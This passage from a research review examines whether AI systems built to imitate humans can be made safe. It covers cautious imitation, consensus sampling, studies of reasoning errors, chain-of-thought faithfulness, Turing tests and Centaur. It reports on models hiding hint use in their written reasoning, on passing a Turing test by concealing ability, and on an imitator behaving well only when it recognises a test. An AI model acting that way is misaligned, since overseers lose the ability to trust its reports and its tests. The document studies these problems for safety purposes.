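They propose using the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy, which they describe as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true model is in the imitator's top set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator, so the RL agent can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

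This removes the errors that come from imperfect imitation, but a KL limit still allows unlikely events to become much more likely. Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, a limit of 1 nat allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 9.5%. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and, like the cautious imitator, it would need an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues expect that the method could produce systems somewhat better than people at their work, but that it might prevent much greater ability.

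### Whether reward generalises further than behaviour

Critics of this approach argue that people can often judge a result even when they can't say what normal behaviour would be. A person can recognise a win at chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria, even if no person would have taken the steps that led to it. Tying a system to human behaviour would rule out many good ways of reaching ordinary goals. A cautious imitator might also ask the demonstrator for help with the same problem the demonstrator couldn't solve.

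The defence is that reward has limits too. If people know enough about a new situation to say which results are good, they may also know enough to say which behaviour would be normal there. This argument seems weak for chess, where the rules define winning completely and a strange move does no harm. It is more convincing for malaria, where a system might reduce the number of counted cases by interfering with the testing or by taking risks that the count leaves out. The teaching agent's reward was also reasonable for ordinary conversation but failed when the agent found silence. A reward can therefore apply to more situations than a record of behaviour and still be a poor guide to which methods are acceptable.

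### Approximations that people can run

The obvious substitute for an enormous list of models is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same demonstrations. The system acts when the networks agree and asks a human when they disagree. In several driving and robotics experiments, using disagreement or predicted error in this way made imitators more robust, though always in settings that restart after a failure.

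The danger is that the networks in an ensemble may agree when none of them has relevant experience. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that, in a simulated door-opening task, an ensemble of imitators was only slightly better than a single network at estimating its uncertainty. It was still overconfident in some regions far from the expert's data, where it would have acted without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

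*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a more practical algorithm related to the cautious imitator. It combines several complete generative models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, but not which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and computes each model's probability of giving that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds, it gives no answer.

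Suppose three of five models are safe. If one compromised model gives a harmful response a probability of 50% and the others give it zero, the three lowest probabilities are zero and the algorithm never accepts the response. If three models give a response 10% and two give it 50%, the algorithm accepts it about 38% of the time when it comes up. In each round, the chance of returning a particular response is no higher than its average probability among the safe models. The risk over *R* rounds is therefore at most *R* times the safe models' average risk. Developers can get this multiplicative bound from models they already have.

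*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding from the vote any models that seem unsafe on a given task, and claims to give operators control over the risk threshold. Both versions measure safety against other models instead of against a person. If the models assumed to be safe all learnt the same mistake from similar data, they will agree on it and the algorithm will let it through. Models that agree closely on each word can also give very different probabilities to a whole page, so the method may often refuse to answer when a task needs a long response.

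## Whether language models reason the way people do

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees hold however an imitator reaches its decisions. Without such guarantees, people have to guess what a system will do, which is easier if it reasons as they would. Yudkowsky expected that a model trained to predict people would not think like a person, and researchers can now check this on real models. Correct answers are weak evidence because different methods can produce the same answer, as when a calculator and an accountant get the same total. Researchers can learn more from a model's mistakes, the computations inside its network and the reasoning it writes down.

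### Mistakes that people make too

When people judge whether an argument is logical, they tend to be swayed by whether they believe its conclusion. "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" sounds logical. Changing "write essays" to "are professors" gives the conclusion "some students are professors", and far fewer people accept that argument. Both arguments have the same invalid form. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

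In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new arguments of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. Like people, every model did better when the believability of the conclusion pointed to the right answer. The arguments that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models, even among arguments of the same type.

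They also used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. People do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of the models also did clearly better with realistic rules. On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were both usually right and the content made little difference.

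Nobody designed these biases into the models. A model might acquire them by copying mistakes in human writing, or it might learn which statements are usually true, and that knowledge might interfere with its logic. Only the second would resemble what psychologists think happens in people.

### Mistakes that depend on how common the text is

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned from the training task instead of from human psychology. They expected a model trained to predict internet text to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

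One task was to decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

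Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2. A person with a pencil would make mistakes on both calculations, but there is no obvious reason they would make many more on the second.

Familiarity can interfere with people's use of simple rules too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) mentions earlier research in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often judged 798 to be odd, and many who got it right still considered it "less even" than 400. Language models' cipher errors still look alien, because a person who loses their place in a cipher writes a few wrong letters, not a fluent sentence about something else.

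### Whether newer models still make them

Both sets of results are now outdated, since the models are several generations old and most had little or no RL training in reasoning. In the retests, both kinds of mistake shrank in more capable models.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. Twelve of the models did better when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was under two points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, which all judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly.

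The average is less informative than it looks. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, and 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without having any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest gap, accepted 16% of the valid arguments. Its tendency to answer "invalid" would alone account for about 43 points of its 47-point gap. The results for the best models are more reliable, because a model that is nearly always right has little room for bias of any kind.

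In Wason's card puzzle, people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, even when the rule contains a "not". *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found an exception among models trained to reason. When the rule described a fact instead of an obligation, these models sometimes preferred the cards it did not mention.

Mistakes that depend on how common the text is have persisted more, at least in the first models trained to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained by RL to work through problems in writing. It was far better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks, and formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from the second letters of words and 100% of the time from the first letters. But its accuracy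 at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote much more reasoning for the rare acronym task than for the common one, so tasks with similar scores can still differ in difficulty.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that giving models an explicit strategy helped most with the less common cipher shifts, which suggests that those shifts still had the most room for improvement. The models it tested were also well behind today's best models. An agent that can run code would avoid the problem by writing a short decoding program, but its success would not show how the network itself reasons.

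### Similar mistakes on different problems

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for humanlike errors in everyday situations instead of formal logic. They gave 142 people and 46 models short stories with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to choose warmer.

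Small changes to the story had large effects on people's answers. When it was about coffee, 79% of people gave the intended answer, but when it was about stew, fewer than 1% did. Some of the unintended answers may not be reasoning errors. A reader may assume that nobody would mention a stove unless the stew was on it, and 99% agreement suggests that people interpreted the story the same way rather than all making the same mistake. A model that copies this interpretation has still learnt something about people.

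Gemma-4-12b matched people best, with almost the same pattern of easy and hard categories (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). People chose the intended answer 71% of the time and Gemma-4-12b 61%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, but both matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model mistakes in more detail using ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers took a program that solved the puzzle and had a language model edit a few lines. They kept an edited program only if it produced the same wrong grid. They found such a program for about half of the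 human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, a simpler rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The models oversimplified in much the same way. The most common type of mistake for both was choosing the right operation but the wrong feature. It made up about 45% of the human errors that the programs reproduced and 43% to 64% of the models' errors. Simple classifiers given one human error and one model error from the same puzzle could tell which was which only 65% to 69% of the time. They did even worse on errors from the models that were more accurate than people.

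But people and models often failed on different puzzles. The correlation between a puzzle's difficulty for people and for a model was 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the correlations among the models ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Someone who had watched many people solve ARC puzzles could therefore guess fairly well what kind of mistake a model would make, but not when it would make one. Knowing when a model will fail is usually more important for deciding whether to trust it with a particular job.

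The method does not show how someone arrived at a wrong answer. A program that reproduces the answer describes a rule they may have applied, and most human errors fitted more than one program. Language models also proposed the edits and sorted the errors into types, which could have made human and machine errors look more alike than they are.

### What happens inside the network

Researchers can intervene in a network in ways they can't with a person. Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. They looked for two groups of heads. Those in the first affected the answer when an irrelevant detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Those in the second responded when an important relation changed, such as north becoming south. They then switched off the heads in each group.

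Gemma-4-12b's answers quickly became less like people's when Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the attention heads that responded to irrelevant details. Switching off the heads that tracked relations did less damage than switching off heads at random. They conclude that the model resembles people because it matches patterns in the content, and they suspect that people do the same. Their evidence about the model is fairly strong, but switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details also reduced its accuracy more, so general damage to the model may explain part of the lost resemblance. Their evidence about people is indirect because the experiment intervened only on the model.

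Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clearer case of a model reaching the same answer a person would by an unfamiliar method. They traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the total, while another works out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

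The model's training text contained plenty of explanations of carrying, but no descriptions of the model's own parallel routes. The model learnt to calculate because that made its answers more accurate, and to explain calculation because people write explanations. Nothing in next-word training makes the explanation match the calculation. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about the curves that Claude uses to predict line breaks, noting that nobody could discover them by asking Claude. People can't report what their neurons are doing either, but the addition case is more troubling because the model described its method in ordinary steps, which a person would expect to be able to check, and the description was wrong.

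Researchers trace a calculation like this by approximating the network with parts that are easier to interpret, following how those parts influence one another on one prompt, and checking the result by changing parts of the real network. They can show that a path through the network contributes to an answer, but showing that nothing else contributes is much harder. Tracing one sum in one small model also doesn't show how larger models add.

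More recent work found a part of the processing that is closer to what a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) drew on a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and a small part, the "global workspace", becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate thought. To look for an equivalent in Claude, they developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the tool measures how internal activity affects the words a model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to express, whether or not it does.

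Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could report these concepts, hold them on request and use them for intermediate steps it never wrote down. Other parts of the network could also use them for many purposes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the workspace in a band of the network's middle layers. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop the brain theory, questioned one of the researchers while Anthropic was still revising its report, and some of the revisions answered their questions.

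This notable similarity in organisation could help people monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but it doesn't show that models follow human steps. Two people can both keep intermediate results in mind while using completely different methods to get them. A tool that searches for concepts a model is ready to put into words may also miss processes that have no words, possibly including the rough-size route in the addition case. The workspace would then be an accurate but incomplete record of the model's reasoning.

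### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Haiku gave its account of carrying after it had answered, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and so can affect it. It clearly did when Abreu and colleagues' model wrote down an intermediate fact. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and a readable one may not be faithful.

In the usual test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions using it in 50 of those cases, the model scores 25%. Some answers change by chance when a model is asked the same question twice, so careful researchers also measure how often that happens without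 a hint.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models had learnt to reason through RL, and they usually wrote a plausible argument for the hinted answer without saying that it came from the hint. The scores are for 2025 models and can't be applied to current ones. They also depend on how readily the researchers count a statement as an admission.

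A model with a low score may still use its written reasoning on harder problems. A hint offers a shortcut, so the model doesn't need its written steps to reach the answer. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down, the steps have to contain information that the model uses. Researchers can test this by altering a step. If a model multiplying 47 by 36 has written 1410 plus 282, they can change the 282 to 292 and see whether it answers 1702. If it still answers 1692, it may have ignored the written step or noticed the error.

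People do not reliably report how they think. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants even justified answers that were wrong. A model that makes up plausible reasons is therefore behaving much as people do, but this similarity doesn't make its reasons any more useful for checking its work.

A model trained on human text writes reasoning that resembles the reasoning in its data. If a developer then uses RL to reward only correct answers, the model learns to write whatever text helps it reach them, whether or not people can read it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, by RL without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek largely fixed this by starting with readable examples and adding a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly reduced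 performance.

A model's written reasoning can be readable and still be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1's answer did not always result from its written reasoning, and that it was unclear how the model settled on an answer after contradictory lines of reasoning. The reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss looked very different again, so RL does not lead to a single style. RL's effect on faithfulness is also mixed. In the Anthropic tests, more RL at first made a model mention the hints it had used more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, the models learnt to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned them in under 2% of cases. In 2026, developers reported that the reasoning of their newest models was becoming harder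 to monitor.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the legible reasoning Conjecture had in mind, and training a model on human reasoning steps wouldn't necessarily solve it.

### Two explanations of the resemblance

People and models may reason alike because they learn from much of the same material under similar pressures. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that biases towards believable conclusions could come from simple learning about the world, with no special mechanism for logic. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say next.

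Different processes can produce the same outputs. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that brains can model the world and plan before they have any language, whereas a language model has to acquire everything from patterns in data. He expects such a model to have uneven abilities. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard American high-school mathematics competition but scored under 75% on a contest for children of about nine. Uneven ability is good evidence that a model does not reason exactly as people do, but a later model could do well on both contests without reasoning any more like a child.

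A high score for predicting human choices, such as that of Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, is compatible with either explanation. To separate them, researchers need cases in which they predict different results:

| What researchers change | If the reasoning is shared | If only the outputs are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Make the wording rarer but keep the steps the same | Models do worse only where people do | Models do worse wherever the text is rare |
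| Remove people's logical mistakes from the training data | The bias towards believable conclusions remains | The bias mostly disappears |
| Train the model until it is more accurate than people | Its remaining failures are on problems people find hard | Its remaining failures are on other problems |
| Alter a written step | The answer changes as a person's would | The answer often stays the same |

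The cipher results are evidence that language models, at least older ones, reason differently from people. The weak agreement between models and people about which ARC puzzles are hard also supports this. But models and people make similar kinds of mistake on those puzzles, which is evidence for shared reasoning, as is the effect of effort. People who took longer over Wason's puzzle did better, and GPT-OSS-120B got 25% of its ARC answers right at its lowest reasoning setting and 72% at its highest, where its errors were also less oversimplified. However, Kulveit's argument about limited resources implies that almost any system that has to limit its computation might use rules that are too simple. Filtering the training data would be the most direct test of whether models copy human biases or develop them independently, but removing every bad argument from a large body of text would be expensive.

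The answer probably differs by task. In everyday judgements about soup and stoves, models seem to draw on what they know about the subject much as people do, while in arithmetic and ciphers they can use methods that no person would. More accurate models also seem to resemble people less in which problems they get wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants a system to be both very capable and predictable in human terms. A lawyer who has learned that her colleagues accept weak arguments for conclusions they like can tell which of their arguments to reread. If a model has lost that bias, it will make fewer mistakes, but she will have less idea where to look for them.

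## How humanlikeness is measured, and what the measurements show

If an AI's safety depends on its staying within a human range, people need a way to test whether it does. Researchers use four main measures, and a system can do well on any one of them without being much like a person.

| What researchers measure | How an unhumanlike system could do well |
|---|---|
| Whether judges can tell it from a person | It hides what it can do |
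| How much probability it gives to the choices people made | It guesses from people's earlier choices without following the task |
| Whether it gets the same items wrong as people | It makes the same mistakes for different reasons |
| Whether its answers vary as much as people's | The variety is right overall, but the answers don't match the individuals |

### Whether judges can tell

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 of these games, played by students and online workers. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and a typical one had eight messages.

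When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, so they were not just guessing.

Interrogators would pick an exact imitator as the human 50% of the time, because they couldn't tell it from a real person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it fitted their idea of a person better than real people did. It also had to hide how much it knew. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who chose a witness because it didn't know something that any AI should know. The test therefore can't set an upper limit on a machine's abilities, since a machine that knows far more than any person can pass by hiding its knowledge.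 Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how well a model can deceive people.

The result also depended on what interrogators tried. Most made small talk. Few said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but those who did were right more often.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the researchers' criterion for passing, but 36 games is a small sample. Judges who could spot the machine 60% of the time would do this badly about one time in five.

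### Predicting the choices people make

A more exact method is to compare a system's choices with those people made in the same situation. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) did this for the Maia chess models, which cover ratings from 1100 to 1900. At best, a model predicted just over 52% of players' moves. Each model was most accurate for players near the rating it had learnt from, and its accuracy fell steadily as players' ratings got further from that level. This is good evidence that the models had learnt how players at a given level play, not just which moves are good. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that a single network given both players' ratings predicted moves better than the earlier models at almost every combination of levels.

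A score of 52% may be closer to perfect than it sounds, because players at the same level often choose different moves. Suppose 70% of players choose one move in a position and 30% choose another. An exact imitator would play the two moves at those rates and match a randomly chosen player 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always played the more common move would match 70% of the time, so a system can score higher by this measure while being less varied than people.

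Log loss avoids this problem because it rewards a system for matching how often people make each choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used it to test a model called Centaur in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published the next year as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made the model by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as text. The data contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people, who gambled on slot machines, memorised lists and steered imaginary spaceships to find treasure. The researchers computed the training loss only on the participants' responses, not on the instructions.

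On people who were not in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. This corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64% instead of 56%. Where psychologists had built a specialised model for a task, Centaur beat it in all but one experiment. Small differences in these scores can depend on the software. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which compared Centaur with models as small as 100 million parameters, reran Centaur under the same conditions and left its published scores out of the ranking.

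Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks. When they replaced the spaceships with flying carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51 and the specialised model's was 0.61. They also used a gambling task with three options, while the most similar tasks in Centaur's training had two. The losses on that task were 0.42 and 0.98, respectively.

They also tested Centaur on questions based on a law school admission test, although Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning. According to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to answer correctly when people did and to fail on questions that people found hard. But its average loss was 1.65. Questions on that test normally have five options, and if the experiment kept that format, a model that gave each option a 20% probability would have had a slightly lower loss of 1.61.

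Agreement about which items are hard also needs a correction for chance. If a person and a model each get 80% of items right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the items. If they agree on 84%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. Without this correction, any two accurate systems look alike, because both are seldom wrong.

### What Centaur's critics found

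Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was following the tasks. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it had predicted people's behaviour best by removing the instructions, removing everything except the list of choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it was given only the list of choices.

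Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reached a similar conclusion. It found that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but underperformed on other tasks when it had no access to earlier choices.

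The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. The text still showed a real person pressing other keys, so a good prediction should have reflected that this person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur's success with a bare list of choices is harder to dismiss. Yet it predicted people best when it had the full text, so it was also using information about the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought that four tasks did not refute the wider research programme but did shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators did not reply to Live Science's request for comment before publication.

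Reliance on earlier choices is a serious weakness in an imitator meant to act, because once it acts alone, those choices are its own. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play some games alone, and in one that separates habit from planning, its runs showed the same mixture of styles as people's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reported less favourable results. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning and must work out the new rule from their mistakes. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, kept following old rules much more often than people do. It also more often abandoned a rule that was still working. On a gambling task that was in its training data, it predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did but imitated people less well when it played alone.

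Researchers can detect such differences by looking at how a system does a task as well as its final score. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) argues that this separates people from machines more reliably than the final score alone, and examines whether training on human choices, as with Centaur, removes the differences.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article from *Science*, reports that he and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction times mean little, because a text model only writes them down as numbers. The digit recall matters more, because a transformer can access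 everything in its input, and training on 10 million human choices had not removed that ability. Whether Centaur stays within the limits of human memory therefore depends on how the prompt is worded.

Bowers's other complaint is that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that prediction is not explanation, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Marcel Binz, who led the work, agreed in The New York Times that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind. He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories, and planned to make the dataset five times larger. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a later project in which Binz and colleagues repeatedly improved a simple, readable model of one task until it predicted people nearly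 as well as Centaur did. This is a promising answer for single tasks. It would matter a good deal to Conjecture, which wanted to build human reasoning out of parts that people understand. Cohen and Hutter's argument needs only humanlike behaviour, so the card-sorting errors are a bigger problem for it than the missing theory.

### The noise ceiling and simulated individuals

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect copy of someone would sometimes disagree with that person's recorded answers. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions again and use how closely the two sets of answers match as a benchmark, known as the noise ceiling.

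For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the main measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model one person's information, excluding the questions being tested, and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table covers questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

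| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the person's agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

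A guesser who knows nothing about the individual gets 75%, so a figure of 92% is further from a perfect copy than it seems. The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guesser and the person's own consistency.

A system can also score above the noise ceiling, the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers. Suppose that each time someone hears a question, they have an 80% chance of saying yes. Their answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always says yes will agree with them 80% of the time. The model scores higher because it is more consistent than the person, which is one way it differs from them.

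Researchers also check the spread of answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers from simulations built from basic facts was only 70% of that of people's answers. Interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. A small loss of spread can matter for safety. If one employee in 20 would refuse to sign a false record, nobody would refuse in a simulated workforce that always gave the typical answer.

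The interviews helped a model predict what people say they think, but not what they do in games with money at stake, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29. Guessing the average choice every time missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulations favoured the most profitable choices more than participants did.

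Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results. They built "digital twins" of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, from trust in hiring algorithms to willingness to share false news. On an accuracy measure based on the distance between answers, the twins scored 74.8%, the same model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, and the twins' answers were less varied than people's on 154 of the outcomes.

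On questions with correct answers, the twins also tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. In a classic experiment, they strongly favoured whichever option was already selected, as people do, but they did not in a new experiment testing the same tendency. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data described the classic experiment. If so, tests that use famous experiments can make a model look more human than it is.

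Unlike Peng's twins, Park and colleagues' best simulations were closer to the individual's answers than to the model's generic ones. Newer models may explain part of this, since an older one corrected some of the distortions less well in Park's study. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The questions also differed, and predicting someone's opinions from their other opinions is easier than predicting their behaviour in an experiment nobody has run before. An imitator at work would more often face the second kind of problem.

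Peng and colleagues also asked human experts to predict how the twins would behave. The experts generally failed, even though the twins were similar enough to people to seem predictable.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument is that the system is safe because it behaves like a person, the evidence has to cover the situations where unhumanlike behaviour would do the most damage. Existing tests mostly cover ordinary conversation, survey questions and games.

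Turing tests like Jones and Bergen's are far too small to detect rare behaviour. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000, GPT-4.5 with its persona did something no person would do. The 254 games played with that persona would have had about a 2.5% chance of including it. This is one reason some researchers look for mathematical guarantees instead.

The stakes were also low. Participants in slot-machine experiments didn't make decisions as consequential as managing a company's bank account, and Park's simulations were weakest in the games, where participants had something to gain. The results apply only to the set-up that researchers tested. Adding a paragraph of instructions doubled the rate at which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person, and different instructions might change how it behaves when it controls a bank account.

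Researchers could get better evidence by putting people and an imitator through the same unusual situation. They might have both do a simulated office job for several weeks, during which a colleague accidentally sends them an administrator's password. The researchers would measure how many people used it, how much people's behavior varied, and how consistently each person acted when a similar chance came up later. They would then run the imitator many times, with a record of its own earlier actions available to it, and compare the full range of its outcomes with the range for people. To stop developers from training for the test, the researchers would invent the situations after training had finished.

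This would still miss an imitator that recognised the test and behaved well because of it. It also works only for situations that researchers can put people in, such as finding an administrator's password in their inbox, which excludes situations like running as a million fast copies.

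## What cognitive architectures show about building humanlike reasoning by hand

Conjecture wanted to design humanlike reasoning, which researchers have been trying to do since at least the early 1980s. These researchers build cognitive architectures, which are explicit designs of memories and processing steps meant to model human thinking. The design stays the same from task to task, so an architecture can do nothing useful until people add knowledge to it. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, whose developers mainly want capable AI agents, and ACT-R, which psychologists mainly use to model human behaviour.

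### How Soar decides and learns

Soar's working memory holds what the agent perceives, its goals and its intermediate results. The agent's skills are production rules, which each give an action to take when certain conditions hold. For example, a rule might mark an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away. Some rules propose things to do, others compare the proposals, and a fixed procedure picks one. Further rules then carry it out, and the cycle starts again. Soar can complete a cycle in about 50 milliseconds.

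Suppose a robot is building a tower and could move any of three blocks, but no rule favours one of them. At this impasse, Soar opens a separate workspace for choosing a block and runs the same cycle there, perhaps simulating each move and comparing the results. If it finds that the red block has to go at the bottom, it returns a preference for that block and the robot carries on.

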